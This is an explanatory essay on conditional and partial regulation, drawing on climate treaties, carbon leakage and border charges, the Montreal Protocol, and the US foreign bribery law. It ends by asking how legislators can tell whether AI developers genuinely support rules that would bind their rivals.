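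The Senate did approve one binding climate agreement that covered China. In September 2022 it voted 69 to 27 for the Kigali Amendment, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Twenty-one Republicans voted in favour, although China has a later timetable than the United States. Before the vote, senators agreed 96 to 0 that China should no longer count as a developing country. Wide coverage evidently helped, but so did the support of American manufacturers, who already made substitutes and expected to profit.

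Trump ordered a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That September he told the UN General Assembly that climate change was the "greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world". The next day China promised for the first time to reduce its total greenhouse gas emissions, by 7–10% from their peak by 2035. Critics thought the target far too low, but it was the nearest China had come to the kind of commitment that senators had demanded in 1997.

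The second withdrawal from Paris took effect in January 2026. That month Trump also ordered the United States out of the 1992 Framework Convention, which the Global Climate Coalition had supported because it contained no binding cuts. So the United States could not justify leaving the convention by objecting to unequal binding limits. The White House listed it among dozens of organisations and treaties that it considered contrary to American interests.

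The Competitive Enterprise Institute had changed its position least. In 1997 it advised attacking climate treaties as bad in themselves, which was much closer to Trump's position in 2025 than the Byrd-Hagel resolution had been. In the institute's *Global Warming Resolution Marks 10th Anniversary* (2007), its director of global warming policy, Myron Ebell, praised the senators' foresight. Ebell later ran Trump's transition team for the Environmental Protection Agency, and the institute campaigned for the United States to leave the Paris Agreement.

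### Offers with the terms written down

The Senate specified what would make the United States refuse a treaty, but not what the country would do if other nations met its conditions. The European Union and Australia made offers that specified what they would do if others met theirs, with targets for 2020.

| Offer | Target without conditions | Higher target | What other countries had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
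| European Union, 2007 | 20% below 1990 | 30% | Comparable cuts by developed countries, adequate contributions from more advanced developing ones |
| Australia, 2009 | 5% below 2000 | 15% | Comparable cuts by advanced economies, substantial restraint by major developing ones |
| Australia, 2009 | 5% below 2000 | 25% | A global deal capable of holding greenhouse gases at the equivalent of 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide |

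The EU never moved to 30%, but it did not clearly break its promise. At Copenhagen, Obama offered to cut emissions 17% from 2005 levels, which was only about 4% below 1990 levels and hardly comparable with the EU's 20%. The climate bill that would have put his offer into law then died in the Senate.

The case for waiting weakened. The European Commission reported in May 2010 that the recession had cut the expected cost of the 20% target from €70 billion to €48 billion a year. It put the cost of a 30% cut at €81 billion a year, only €11 billion more than governments had been willing to pay for 20%. Some governments wanted to go further without waiting for other countries, but in June 2011 Poland alone blocked a statement by environment ministers supporting deeper cuts. The EU's emissions in 2020 were about 31% below 1990 levels. The pandemic accounted for several percentage points of that,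 since the figure for 2019 was about 24%.

Little evidence suggests that the offer persuaded anyone else to do more. The extra ten points amounted to roughly half a billion tonnes a year, or 1% of world emissions, which gave a large emitter little reason to change its plans. In October 2014, weeks before the American and Chinese announcement, EU leaders agreed to cut emissions by at least 40% by 2030 without making any part of the target conditional.

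Australia's terms were more exact. For the 25% target, advanced economies together had to promise cuts of at least 25% from 1990 levels, and major developing economies had to bring their emissions at least 20% below where they would otherwise have been in 2020. Anyone could compare these figures with governments' promises at Copenhagen, which plainly fell short. The terms for the 15% target left more room for judgement.

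Prime Minister Kevin Rudd had made Australia's higher emissions targets conditional on what other countries did, but politics changed before anyone ruled on whether the conditions had been met. The Senate twice rejected his emissions trading scheme in 2009. In April 2010 he postponed it until at least the end of 2012, and said he would proceed only when it was clearer what the United States, China and India were doing. The scheme meant to deliver even the 5% cut now depended on other countries too. A later government introduced a carbon price, and Tony Abbott won the 2013 election on a promise to abolish it.

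In February 2014 the Climate Change Authority, an independent body that advises the Australian government, concluded that other countries had done enough to justify Australia going beyond its 5% target. It recommended 15%, plus four percentage points for the amount by which Australia had beaten its Kyoto target. Abbott kept the target at 5%. The government was free to change its terms, and he had already said that he would not go further unless other countries accepted similar binding targets, a stricter test than the one Australia had published in 2009.

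## What research says about conditional climate action

Governments that made climate policy conditional on other nations' actions were relying, like most scholars, on the theory of collective action, which holds that each country gains by free-riding, or leaving the emissions cuts to others. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2018; final version in *Global Environmental Politics*, 2020), Aklin and Mildenberger argued that the evidence for this theory was weak compared with its influence.

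Aklin and Mildenberger used quantitative data, archives and interviews with political insiders to test two predictions. If fear of free-riding drove climate policy, governments should match one another's efforts and do little until a treaty restrained free riders. They found neither pattern. Many cases fit this finding. Finland, Norway and Sweden taxed carbon by 1991, before any climate treaty existed. After President Bush rejected Kyoto in 2001, the European Union ratified it anyway and opened a carbon market in 2005.

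Their own explanation is that groups within each country fight over who pays. Climate policy takes money from coal owners, heavy industry and their workers, and benefits other groups, so it changes when a different side gains power. This fits the American reversals on the Paris Agreement, each of which followed a change of party in the White House.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that standard models of collective action make neither of the two predictions, so the tests could not count against them. For example, suppose ten identical countries each gain 1 from every tonne of emissions that any of them cuts. The first tonne a country cuts costs it almost nothing, and each further tonne costs more. A selfish country cuts until the next tonne costs 1. If all ten acted in their common interest, each would cut until the next tonne cost 10. So free riders make some cuts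 without a treaty, though far too few, and in this example they cut the same amount whatever the others do.

Aklin and Mildenberger replied in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023) that this evidence is still missing. In the original article they had also argued that free-riding and domestic conflict often predict the same behaviour, which makes the debate hard to settle. Free-riding may well explain why countries do too little. But to justify waiting, a government needs the stronger claim that a country cannot act until its rivals do, and the evidence counts against that claim.

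One country's climate efforts can make action easier for others. German subsidies for solar panels created a market that helped manufacturers, many of them Chinese, cut prices for everyone. Melnick, a political scientist at New York University, finds that countries' climate efforts tend to rise together, whereas countries that were free riding would do less as others did more.

### Whether voters want their country to wait

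A government might still have to wait if its voters refused to make sacrifices that foreigners did not share. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, Tingley and Tomz (2013) looked for such voters in polls from 26 countries. In a 2009 survey of the United States and 12 European countries, an average of 79% said their country, or Europe, should do as much as it could even if others did less, while 21% wanted to do just as much as others. In a World Bank poll of 16 mostly developing countries, 86% favoured action whether or not other governments reached an agreement, and 8% favoured it only if they did.

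The questions in nine American surveys between 2002 and 2013 were closer to the Senate's 1997 condition because they named China and India. On average, 80% of those with an opinion wanted the United States to cut emissions regardless of what other countries did, and 7% wanted no cuts. Just 9% said the country should act only if both industrial and developing countries did.

People may overstate their support for climate action when answering a survey costs them nothing. Tingley and Tomz checked this by looking separately at respondents to the World Bank survey who expected climate action to raise energy prices. In every country, those respondents supported unconditional action at least as much as the rest. This reduces the concern but doesn't remove it, because the survey didn't require anyone to pay the higher prices they expected.

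Tingley and Tomz also asked 708 American adults, recruited online, how much fossil fuel the United States should use in five situations, ranging from most other countries using much more to most using much less. They scored the answers from −100, for a large increase, to 100, for a large cut. The average was 53 if other countries kept their use the same, 64 if they cut it a little and above 70 if they cut it a lot. The average didn't fall if other countries used more. About 55% of respondents gave the same answer in all five situations, and 23% consistently followed other countries up or down.

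The sample contained about twice as many Democrats as Republicans, but the pattern was similar in both parties. A greater weakness is that every participant saw all five situations, which may have encouraged them to look consistent.

In an experiment within the survey, respondents read about a country that had promised to use less fossil fuel and then used much more. Tingley and Tomz told a random half that the promise was a treaty. Only 3% of respondents without a treaty and 2% with one wanted America to retaliate by burning more fuel. But 37% wanted to cut off trade with the country when the promise was informal, and 51% when it was a treaty. These people were willing to punish a free rider, but preferred to do it through trade while their own country kept cutting its fuel use.

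Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer of ETH Zurich surveyed about 1,200 people in the United States and about 1,200 in India. Takemura (2015), in *Citizens Support Unilateral Climate Action*, reports that most respondents rated a policy about the same whether or not it depended on other countries or included sanctions against those that did less. Bernauer and Gampfer also gave some people an argument against acting alone. Americans, for example, read that their country produced only a fifth of carbon emissions and so could not solve the problem alone. Support for unilateral action fell from 72% to 60% in the United States and from 60% to 58% in India. The argument changed the minds of about one in six American supporters, which could decide a close vote, but left a majority in favour.

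Later studies mostly agree. Bernauer, Dong and colleagues (2016), in *Unilateral or Reciprocal Climate Policy?*, found strong support in China for unilateral policy. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, in *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, asked 3,000 people in China and 3,007 in the United States to choose between pairs of climate agreements with randomly varied features. They also gave randomly assigned groups different facts about coal use at home and abroad. People in both countries preferred agreements with more members, and Americans especially wanted China included. Yet news that others were burning more coal barely affected the Chinese answers. The largest drop the paper highlights was 12 percentage points, after news of rising British coal use, and even then the most popular agreement kept more than 75% support.

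So people can want everyone to join without wanting their own country to wait. The coal figures may overstate their willingness to act before others do, because burning less coal also cleans the local air. *Domestic provision of global public goods*, another pair of survey experiments in the two countries, found a more mixed reaction. Cuts abroad raised support for action at home, while the response to increases abroad depended on which country was responsible and on what the respondent's own country had done before.

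The main contrary finding is from *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* (Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout, 2022), which concludes from experiments in France, Germany, Britain and the United States that people care about other countries' efforts, largely because they want costs to be fair. The Engineer's *public more likely to support climate action if other countries commit* gives the size of the effect. When the monthly cost to a household roughly doubled (in Germany, from €39 to €77), support fell by 7 percentage points if carbon prices stayed low abroad and by about 5 if households in other industrial countries also faced high costs. Matching action abroad reduced the drop by about 2 points, so a household's own higher bill mattered more than costs abroad.

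A conditional promise also seems a poor way to persuade foreigners. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, surveyed more than 10,000 people in large emitting countries, from the United States to Indonesia. Another country's promise to cut emissions if others did the same did not make respondents want larger cuts at home. An unconditional promise did, but only slightly, and only when it was more ambitious than what the respondent already wanted. Aklin and colleagues suggest a conditional pledge may look like a lack of commitment. In most countries, people wanted their own government to attach conditions only to the last part of an already ambitious promise. The EU's offer to move from 20% to 30% had that form, though its first 20% may not have been ambitious enough.

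If most voters would support acting alone, something else must have held governments back. Tingley and Tomz suggested that interest groups may have blocked action, or that leaders may have delayed it to win concessions from abroad. Steffen Kallbekken, a Norwegian climate researcher, told Takemura that he would have liked the Bernauer and Gampfer study to examine industry's views, since what is politically feasible depends on industry as well as the public. A steel company, unlike a voter, might lose customers to foreign competitors that don't pay a carbon price.

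### How much carbon leaks

Economists measure leakage as the rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home. If Europe cuts 100 tonnes and other countries emit 12 more as a result, leakage is 12% and the world is still 88 tonnes better off. A climate rule achieves nothing only if leakage reaches 100%. (A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm anywhere, whereas the displacement formula for AI has to allow for rivals whose work is more dangerous.)

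Most economic models predict fairly modest leakage. Christoph Böhringer and colleagues compared 12 models in 2012, all simulating a 20% emissions cut by most of the developed world. Estimates ranged from 5% to 19% and averaged 12%. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion reviewed 25 studies in 2014 and found a typical range of 5% to 25%. A few models give much higher figures. Mustafa Babiker calculated in 2005 that leakage could reach 130% if heavy industries had large economies of scale and could easily move. At that level, developed countries' cuts would raise world emissions.

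Researchers who looked for leakage from the EU's carbon market have mostly found none. Since 2005 the market has required power stations and factories to hand over an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan (2019) found no sign that it had shifted manufacturing trade towards countries without a carbon price. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) followed 1,122 multinational companies from 2007 to 2014 and found no evidence that those with plants under the EU scheme had moved emissions to their plants elsewhere. Jonathan Colmer and colleagues (2024) found that French manufacturers in the scheme cut emissions by 14–16% without shrinking.

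The Kyoto Protocol may have caused more carbon leakage. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2015) estimated that countries with binding targets increased the carbon contained in their imports from countries without them by about 8%. They tried to separate this effect from that of China's entry into the World Trade Organization at almost the same time, but nobody can do so perfectly.

The models and the data differ partly because they describe different policies. Modellers usually assume that every factory pays a carbon price high enough to force large cuts. But the European price stayed below €10 a tonne for most of 2012 to 2017, and governments gave most heavy industry free allowances. A factory could lose its free allowances if it closed or cut production sharply, so it had a reason to stay in Europe. Naegele and Zaklan estimate that, for about 95% of European manufacturing sectors, the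 scheme cost less than 1% of what companies spent on materials.

The data also leave out some leakage. When Europe burns less oil and coal, world prices fall and other countries burn more. In many models this accounts for much of the leakage, but a comparison of European companies cannot detect it. Steelworks last for decades, so a company may respond to a carbon price by building its next plant abroad, long after a study has ended. The European evidence is therefore reassuring about a low carbon price with free allowances, but much less informative about a price of €80 without them.

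Free allowances were an expensive response to the leakage argument. Ralf Martin and colleagues (2014) interviewed managers at more than 700 manufacturers in six European countries about how carbon pricing would affect their plans. They concluded that governments had given away far more allowances than necessary to keep companies from moving.

### Charging at the border

A government can also respond to foreign competitors that pay no carbon price by charging for the carbon emitted in making imports. The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism does this for iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. From October 2023 until the end of 2025, importers only had to report emissions. For goods imported since 1 January 2026, they must also buy certificates, which go on sale in 2027. The certificate price follows the EU carbon price, and importers can deduct any carbon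 price already paid in the country of origin.

If making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide, a European producer with no free allowances would owe €160 at a carbon price of €80 a tonne. An importer who paid nothing would have a €160 advantage, which a full border charge would remove. The EU is phasing in the charge as it withdraws free allowances, so that European producers do not get both kinds of protection. It withdraws 2.5% of the free allowances in 2026, 48.5% by 2030 and all of them by 2034.

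A border charge stops only some leakage. In the comparison by Böhringer and colleagues, border charges reduced average leakage from 12% to 8%. They do not help European companies compete in export markets or counter the fall in world fuel prices. Foreign companies can also send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere.

The deduction for carbon prices paid abroad gives other governments a reason to introduce their own. If Turkish steel exporters must pay for their carbon anyway, Turkey would rather collect the money than let the EU collect it. In 2025, Turkey passed a law to set up a carbon market, and China extended its market to steel, cement and aluminium. China had long planned that step, so the European charge was at most one cause of it.

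### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a stronger inducement in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Countries in the club would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside it. The tariff would penalise countries for staying out, whereas a border charge tries to equalise costs on a few products.

Suppose joining a climate club would cost a country $5 billion a year in emissions cuts and save it $1 billion in climate damage, a net loss of $4 billion. The country sells $200 billion of goods a year to the club, and its exporters absorb half of any tariff. Staying out then costs it $1 billion for each percentage point of tariff, so it should join once the tariff exceeds 4%.

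| Situation (invented numbers) | Net cost of joining | Tariff above which joining pays |
|---|---|---|
| Club buys $200 billion of the country's goods | $4 billion | 4% |
| Club buys only $50 billion | $4 billion | 16% |
| Club buys $200 billion, but requires twice the cuts | $18 billion | 18% |

In the last row, the country makes twice the emissions cuts at twice the average cost, so its total cost quadruples to $20 billion, while its own climate benefit only doubles to $2 billion. The table shows two weaknesses of a club. A small club has little power to attract members, so a large economy has to start it, and a club that requires larger cuts needs a much higher tariff.

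Nordhaus found much the same in a model of 15 regions. Without a penalty for outsiders, no large club held together. Tariffs of a few per cent brought in most regions at a carbon price of $25 a tonne, but at $100 even a 10% tariff left many outside. He assumed that outsiders would not retaliate with tariffs, which now looks optimistic, and acknowledged that governments would have to change international trade law to allow the penalty. The Climate Club that Germany promoted through the G7 opened in 2023 without a tariff, the feature that makes Nordhaus's design work.

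### What companies did when offered a border charge

European heavy industry had complained for years that its foreign competitors paid nothing for their carbon emissions. The border charge addressed most of that complaint, and some companies had asked for one. In the Financial Times in 2017, Lakshmi Mittal, then head of the steelmaker ArcelorMittal, called for a carbon border tax.

The steel and cement associations, Eurofer and Cembureau, supported a border charge but wanted to keep their free allowances alongside it until at least 2030. In the steel example, a producer with free allowances for all its emissions would owe nothing while an importer paid €160. The charge would then give the European producer an advantage, rather than just removing the importer's. In March 2021 the European Parliament endorsed a border charge, but only after members had removed a call to phase out free allowances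 quickly. The final law phases them out slowly, by 2034.

The associations had some good reasons for caution. Nobody had run such a scheme before, and importers might evade it. A company that exports a fifth of its steel would also lose its free allowances on that fifth and get nothing in return. But these reasons justify help for exports, and perhaps a trial period, rather than free allowances for steel sold in Europe, which the charge on imports would protect. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a temporary fund for producers still at risk of carbon leakage.

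Aluminium producers asked for their industry to be left out of Europe's border charge at first. Much of their carbon cost reaches them through electricity bills, but the charge on imported aluminium covers only emissions from the plant itself. Foreign producers could also send Europe the metal they make with hydropower. Aluminium producers objected to a border charge that did not match their costs, so their objection doesn't show whether they would have accepted one that did.

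Some American politicians want the border charge without the domestic carbon price. In 2023, Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced a bill that would charge imports according to the pollution from making them. It would protect American manufacturers from dirtier competitors without requiring them to cut their own emissions.

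## Partial rules that led to universal ones

European steelmakers that had to pay for their carbon emissions wanted importers to pay too. People who argue against partial rules overlook such reactions because they treat partial and universal rules as alternatives. If a partial rule leads the companies it binds to press for a universal one, defeating the partial rule could make the universal one less likely.

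The United States restricted its own companies' use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and a treaty followed nine years later. It also banned its companies from bribing foreign officials, and a treaty on bribery followed twenty years later.

### The American ban on CFC sprays

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, foams and, most of all, spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Consumers began to avoid CFC sprays, and in 1978 the US government banned most of them. A few other countries also acted, but the big European producers went on selling CFCs for spray cans.

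Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, report an estimate that American CFC manufacturers lost 20% of the world market because the United States acted alone. Much of that loss may have come from lower demand rather than from foreign companies taking sales. If American companies make 50 of the world's 100 units and a ban ends demand for 20 of them, those companies lose sales equal to 20% of the world market even if no foreign company sells anything extra. CFCs were also expensive to ship relative to their price, so producers mostly sold close to their factories.

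World CFC production fell and stayed below its 1974 peak through 1983, according to DuPont, an American company and the largest producer. It had climbed back by 1986, mostly because of growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams. So the ban, together with the consumer reaction before it, held down world production for about a decade, even though large producers abroad were not bound by it.

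The ban did not immediately make the industry want a treaty. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed regulating the remaining uses of CFCs and eventually banning them. DuPont helped found a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist the proposal. Scientists then lowered their estimates of ozone loss, the Reagan administration showed little interest in further rules, and DuPont stopped its research on substitutes.

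### DuPont asks for a treaty

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The same year, governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. In September 1986 the Alliance and then DuPont announced that they would support international limits. DuPont wrote that nobody could yet say how fast emissions could safely grow, and that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective". A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s.

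New science partly explains why governments and companies acted when they did. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* credits the discovery of the ozone hole with spurring governments on from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol. But scientists were still arguing about whether CFCs had caused the hole when governments signed the protocol, and the strongest evidence came just afterwards. European producers had access to the same research as DuPont and drew a different conclusion. They reluctantly accepted limits that would let output keep growing, and the French company Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations, as Falkner (2005) recounts in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*.

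Another explanation is that DuPont already had substitutes to sell. Maxwell and Briscoe write that chemical companies had identified promising substitutes by the early 1980s. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, calls it a mistake to think that substitutes were readily available in 1987, since DuPont had resumed its research only the year before. The two accounts are compatible, because in 1986 DuPont described compounds that would work for some uses but that customers had no reason to buy. It said it could supply substitutes in volume in about five years if the incentives changed. Forecasts put their price at five to ten times that of CFCs. The substitutes therefore gave DuPont a reason to want a treaty, because customers around the world would buy them only if governments restricted CFCs. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*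 argues that progress on alternatives had made political action easier long before Montreal. That is fair, but the first ozone controversy in the 1970s had prompted much of the early research.

Fear of a stricter American law best explains why American companies moved before European ones. Maxwell and Briscoe found that in 1986 a DuPont environmental manager and the Alliance's director both thought such a law was inevitable unless the industry acted. A legal settlement had also given the EPA until late 1987 to decide whether to regulate further. DeSombre concludes that American companies preferred uniform international rules to the stricter domestic rules they otherwise expected. In 1987 DuPont told Congress that there was no immediate crisis "that demands unilateral regulation", according to Greenpeace's critical history *Du Pont*.

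The comparison with Europe is imperfect because European producers still had a large aerosol business to protect, though they had it partly because their governments had not followed the American ban. DuPont's motives are hard to establish, since it gave different explanations to different audiences, as Smith (1998) points out.

DuPont also got a weaker rule than the one it feared. The EPA and environmental groups wanted to phase out CFCs within a decade, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30 years. A company that asks for a universal rule may therefore also want a milder one.

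The protocol let two-thirds of its members tighten the limits on chemicals it already covered, and the new limits bound even members that had voted against them. By 1992 governments had replaced the milder rule, a 50% cut, with a requirement that developed countries phase out the main CFCs completely by 1996.

DuPont's interests changed along with the rules. In 1975 it pledged to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. In March 1988 it announced that it would stop, days after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere. Congress was by then considering cuts beyond those in the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. In 1991, having invested in substitutes, DuPont urged the EPA to speed up the phase-out.

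### Bringing in the other countries

The Montreal Protocol would take effect only after at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it. So no country had to start cutting until countries that made up most of the market had committed to do the same.

The protocol also used trade bans to discourage countries from staying out. From 1990, members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members, and they later extended the ban to products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Companies therefore could not avoid the limits by moving factories to a non-member country and exporting to members. Non-members that could show they met the limits could be exempt from the bans.

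The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of CFCs per person ten extra years to comply. In 1990 richer countries added a fund to help these countries pay for the switch away from CFCs. It started at $160 million, with another $80 million available if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every member of the United Nations has since ratified it.

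Smugglers exploited the different deadlines. CFCs remained legal to make in developing countries, and Russia stopped production late. High taxes made legal CFCs expensive in the United States. DeSombre cites industry estimates from the mid-1990s that up to 20% of the CFCs then in use came from the black market. She expected the problem to shrink as owners replaced old car air conditioners, which accounted for most of the demand.

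### A bribery law for Americans

In the mid-1970s, investigators discovered that American companies had been paying off foreign officials. The aircraft maker Lockheed, which depended on government loan guarantees, had bribed politicians in several allied countries. In 1977 Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), which made it a crime to bribe a foreign official to win business. Brewster (2017) explains in *Enforcing the FCPA* that legislators worried about America's reputation in the Cold War and about companies hiding slush funds from shareholders. Congress could act on both concerns without waiting for other countries.

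American companies complained, correctly, that their competitors were still legally free to bribe. Germany and Britain did not ban foreign bribery and even let companies deduct bribes from their taxable income. The cost of the American ban is harder to establish. In a government survey published in 1981, more than 30% of the responding companies with foreign business said the law had caused American firms to lose business. But these companies disliked the law, and a company that loses a contract seldom knows exactly why.

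Some companies lobbied to repeal the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, while others, including General Electric, wanted a treaty that would bind their competitors. General Electric had settled charges under the act and came to believe that doing business without bribes was in its interest.

Presidents of both parties responded by keeping the law but rarely enforcing it. Brewster counts 40 cases from 1977 to 1996, or two a year. Rare enforcement kept the burden on companies low enough for the law to survive. But an unlucky company still faced prosecution and embarrassment, so demand for a treaty continued.

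Extending the rule took several attempts. A United Nations committee drafted an agreement in the late 1970s, but governments never adopted it. When Congress amended the FCPA in 1988, it left the ban in place and asked the president to negotiate with the other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that included America's main commercial rivals. The OECD's members agreed on a nonbinding recommendation in 1994.

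In November 1997, 29 countries agreed on a binding convention that required each of them to make bribing foreign officials a crime. The agreement followed what the Los Angeles Times' *29 Countries Commit to Pact Against Bribery* called a "bruising diplomatic campaign" by three administrations. ASIL's *The OECD Convention on Bribery* reports an objection that the playing field was still not level, because governments could write their own definitions of bribery and did not have to impose criminal penalties on companies.

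The convention changed American enforcement more than anyone else's. Congress extended the FCPA in 1998 to anyone who furthered a bribe while on American territory, according to the OECD's *Review of Implementation of the Convention and 1997 Recommendation*. The law already covered foreign companies with shares listed in the United States. Their governments had often obstructed American investigations, but after 1997 many helped collect evidence. Brewster counts 428 cases from 1997 to 2016, more than ten times as many as in the previous two decades. Foreign companies received seven of the ten largest penalties, led by Germany's Siemens at $800 million.

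Brewster argues that prosecutors were freer to be strict with American companies once they could charge those companies' rivals too. The timing supports her argument, though she thinks a 2002 law against accounting fraud, which gave prosecutors new tools, also contributed to the surge in cases late that decade. By 2014, well over half the countries in the convention had still never prosecuted anyone for foreign bribery. American officials had wanted other governments to enforce the same rule against their own companies, but American prosecutors often ended up bringing those cases.

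### The 2025 pause

President Trump paused most new enforcement of the FCPA in February 2025. The pause was to last 180 days while the attorney general wrote new guidelines, and she could extend it or make exceptions, according to the ABA Journal's *Trump pauses enforcement of foreign bribery law*. The administration claimed that excessive and unpredictable enforcement made American companies less competitive.

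American companies had made much the same complaint in the 1970s, when their rivals really were free to bribe. By 2025 the OECD convention had more than 40 members, including nearly all the large Western exporters. The complaint still had some basis, because many members rarely prosecuted anyone and China had not joined. But if the United States enforced its law less against everyone, foreign companies that bribe would benefit too, including those that had paid most of the largest penalties.

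The Justice Department ended the pause in June 2025 with guidelines directing prosecutors to focus on cases involving drug cartels, national security, serious misconduct or harm to identifiable American companies. The winter edition of Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026) reports that the department resolved two corporate cases in the second half of 2025 and indicted a third company, while the Securities and Exchange Commission, which also enforces the FCPA, brought no new cases that year. McBride's *The State Of FCPA Enforcement* found only one corporate enforcement action dated 2026 on the department's list, last updated in July. That action concerned Scoular, an American company that paid more than $10 million over bribes to Mexican officials.

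The Justice Department still prosecuted individuals, and in November 2026 it brought its first case under the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, a newer law aimed at officials who demand bribes (WilmerHale, *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act*, 2026). But Nephew's *A Year Later* (2026) concluded that the pause and staff cuts had weakened American enforcement and leadership against corruption.

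Other governments kept acting against corruption after the United States pulled back. The summer edition of Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026) reports that the European Union adopted a new anti-corruption directive and that British prosecutors made their first deferred prosecution agreement in several years. Australia and Brazil also resolved long-running foreign bribery investigations, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026). Most of this work had probably begun before the pause, so it is weak evidence that other countries stepped in to replace American prosecutors. But it does suggest that a rule can survive after the country that started it loses enthusiasm, once other countries have written it into their own laws.

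### Why a bound company wants its rivals bound

A partial rule can give a company that opposed any rule a reason to support a universal one. Suppose that obeying a rule costs the company 6, and that rivals who need not obey it take sales worth another 4. Before any rule exists, the company opposes a universal one because it would lose 6. Once a law binds it alone, it loses 10, and extending the law to its rivals would recover 4.

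The company would gain more from repeal, which would recover all 10. It should lobby for a wider rule only if that effort is at least 2.5 times as likely to succeed as lobbying for repeal. The ratio falls to about 1.4 if a wider rule would also create a market worth 3 to the company for its new products. DuPont had both reasons to ask for a treaty, since it expected to profit from substitutes and saw little chance of avoiding regulation at home.

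A partial rule therefore has to look likely to survive before companies will try to extend it. It also has to cost them something, or they will not care whether their rivals obey it. In 1997 American companies faced no national limits on carbon emissions, so they had no such costs to share with their rivals, and a climate treaty would have brought most of them only new costs.

The country that acts first also needs leverage over the others. The ozone treaty's members could close their markets to countries that stayed out, as Europe now partly does with its border charge on carbon. American bribery prosecutors could threaten companies with shares listed in New York. A small country with the same laws would have had far less influence.

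Finally, it must be possible to extend the rule to rivals. Fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated CFC production, and most of America's competitors for foreign contracts in the 1990s came from OECD countries. A rule is harder to extend to thousands of small producers, or to companies that need nothing from the countries that have adopted it and whose own government sees no advantage in joining. It is unclear whether a law on American AI developers would lead them to press for a wider one soon enough, as companies already following California's law did when they backed matching laws in other states.

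Not every company has to change sides. Maxwell and Briscoe describe an alliance of "the green and the greedy" between environmentalists and companies that expected to gain from regulation. General Electric similarly supported the campaign against bribery while other American companies were still asking for repeal.

### When activity moves and the rule disappears

The ozone and bribery laws are famous partly because they ended in treaties, so they do not show how often partial rules spread. Sweden's tax on share trading is a well-documented failure. The country introduced it in 1984 and doubled it in 1986, to 2% on a purchase and sale combined. The economist Steven Umlauf found that 60% of trading in the eleven most active Swedish shares then moved to London.

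Investors could avoid the tax by using a foreign broker, so they had no need to ask Britain to adopt it. Sweden also could not make Britain adopt it. The Swedish government halved the tax at the start of 1991 and abolished it by the end of the year.

Britain still collects its own tax on purchases of shares in British companies. The tax applies wherever the buyer and seller trade, so moving the trade abroad does not avoid it.

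## How to tell conditional support from opposition to any rule

DuPont called for international limits on CFCs in 1986 and governments signed a treaty a year later, so anyone could compare what the company had asked for with what it then did. Governments are not negotiating any treaty that would limit frontier AI, so a developer that says it would accept a rule binding everyone may never have to prove it. A developer that would oppose every rule can make the same claim. To tell them apart, legislators have to look at choices that the two kinds of developer would make differently.

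### Choices that separate the two

| Question | Conditional cooperator | Unconditional opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Does its objection stay the same when a rule covers more rivals? | Drops the complaint about unbound rivals | Keeps objecting, or finds a new complaint |
| Does it back a wide rule once a bill exists? | Yes, perhaps with amendments | Finds fault with whichever bill might pass |
| Does it spend money and influence on getting rivals bound? | Yes | Spends them on stopping the partial rule |
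| Does it accept cheap duties that bind only some companies? | Usually | Only if refusing would look worse |
| Does it propose ways to bind rivals? | Yes, in enough detail to enforce | Leaves the problem to others |

An opponent can fake some of these answers more cheaply than others. Suppose a legislator thinks a company is equally likely to be either type. Suppose also that 90% of conditional cooperators would accept a cheap duty, and so would 60% of opponents, because accepting costs little and looks good. If the company accepts, the chance that it is a conditional cooperator rises only from 50% to 60%. If it refuses, the chance falls to 20%. Backing a strict national bill that might pass is much harder to fake. If 80% of conditional cooperators would do it and only 20% of opponents, a company that does it is 80% likely to be a conditional cooperator. (All these percentages are invented.)

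The question about wider coverage can take years to answer. After the Byrd-Hagel Resolution, it took 18 years for nearly every country to make a climate pledge. Hagel then asked Congress not to block a deal, while McConnell continued to oppose limits at home.

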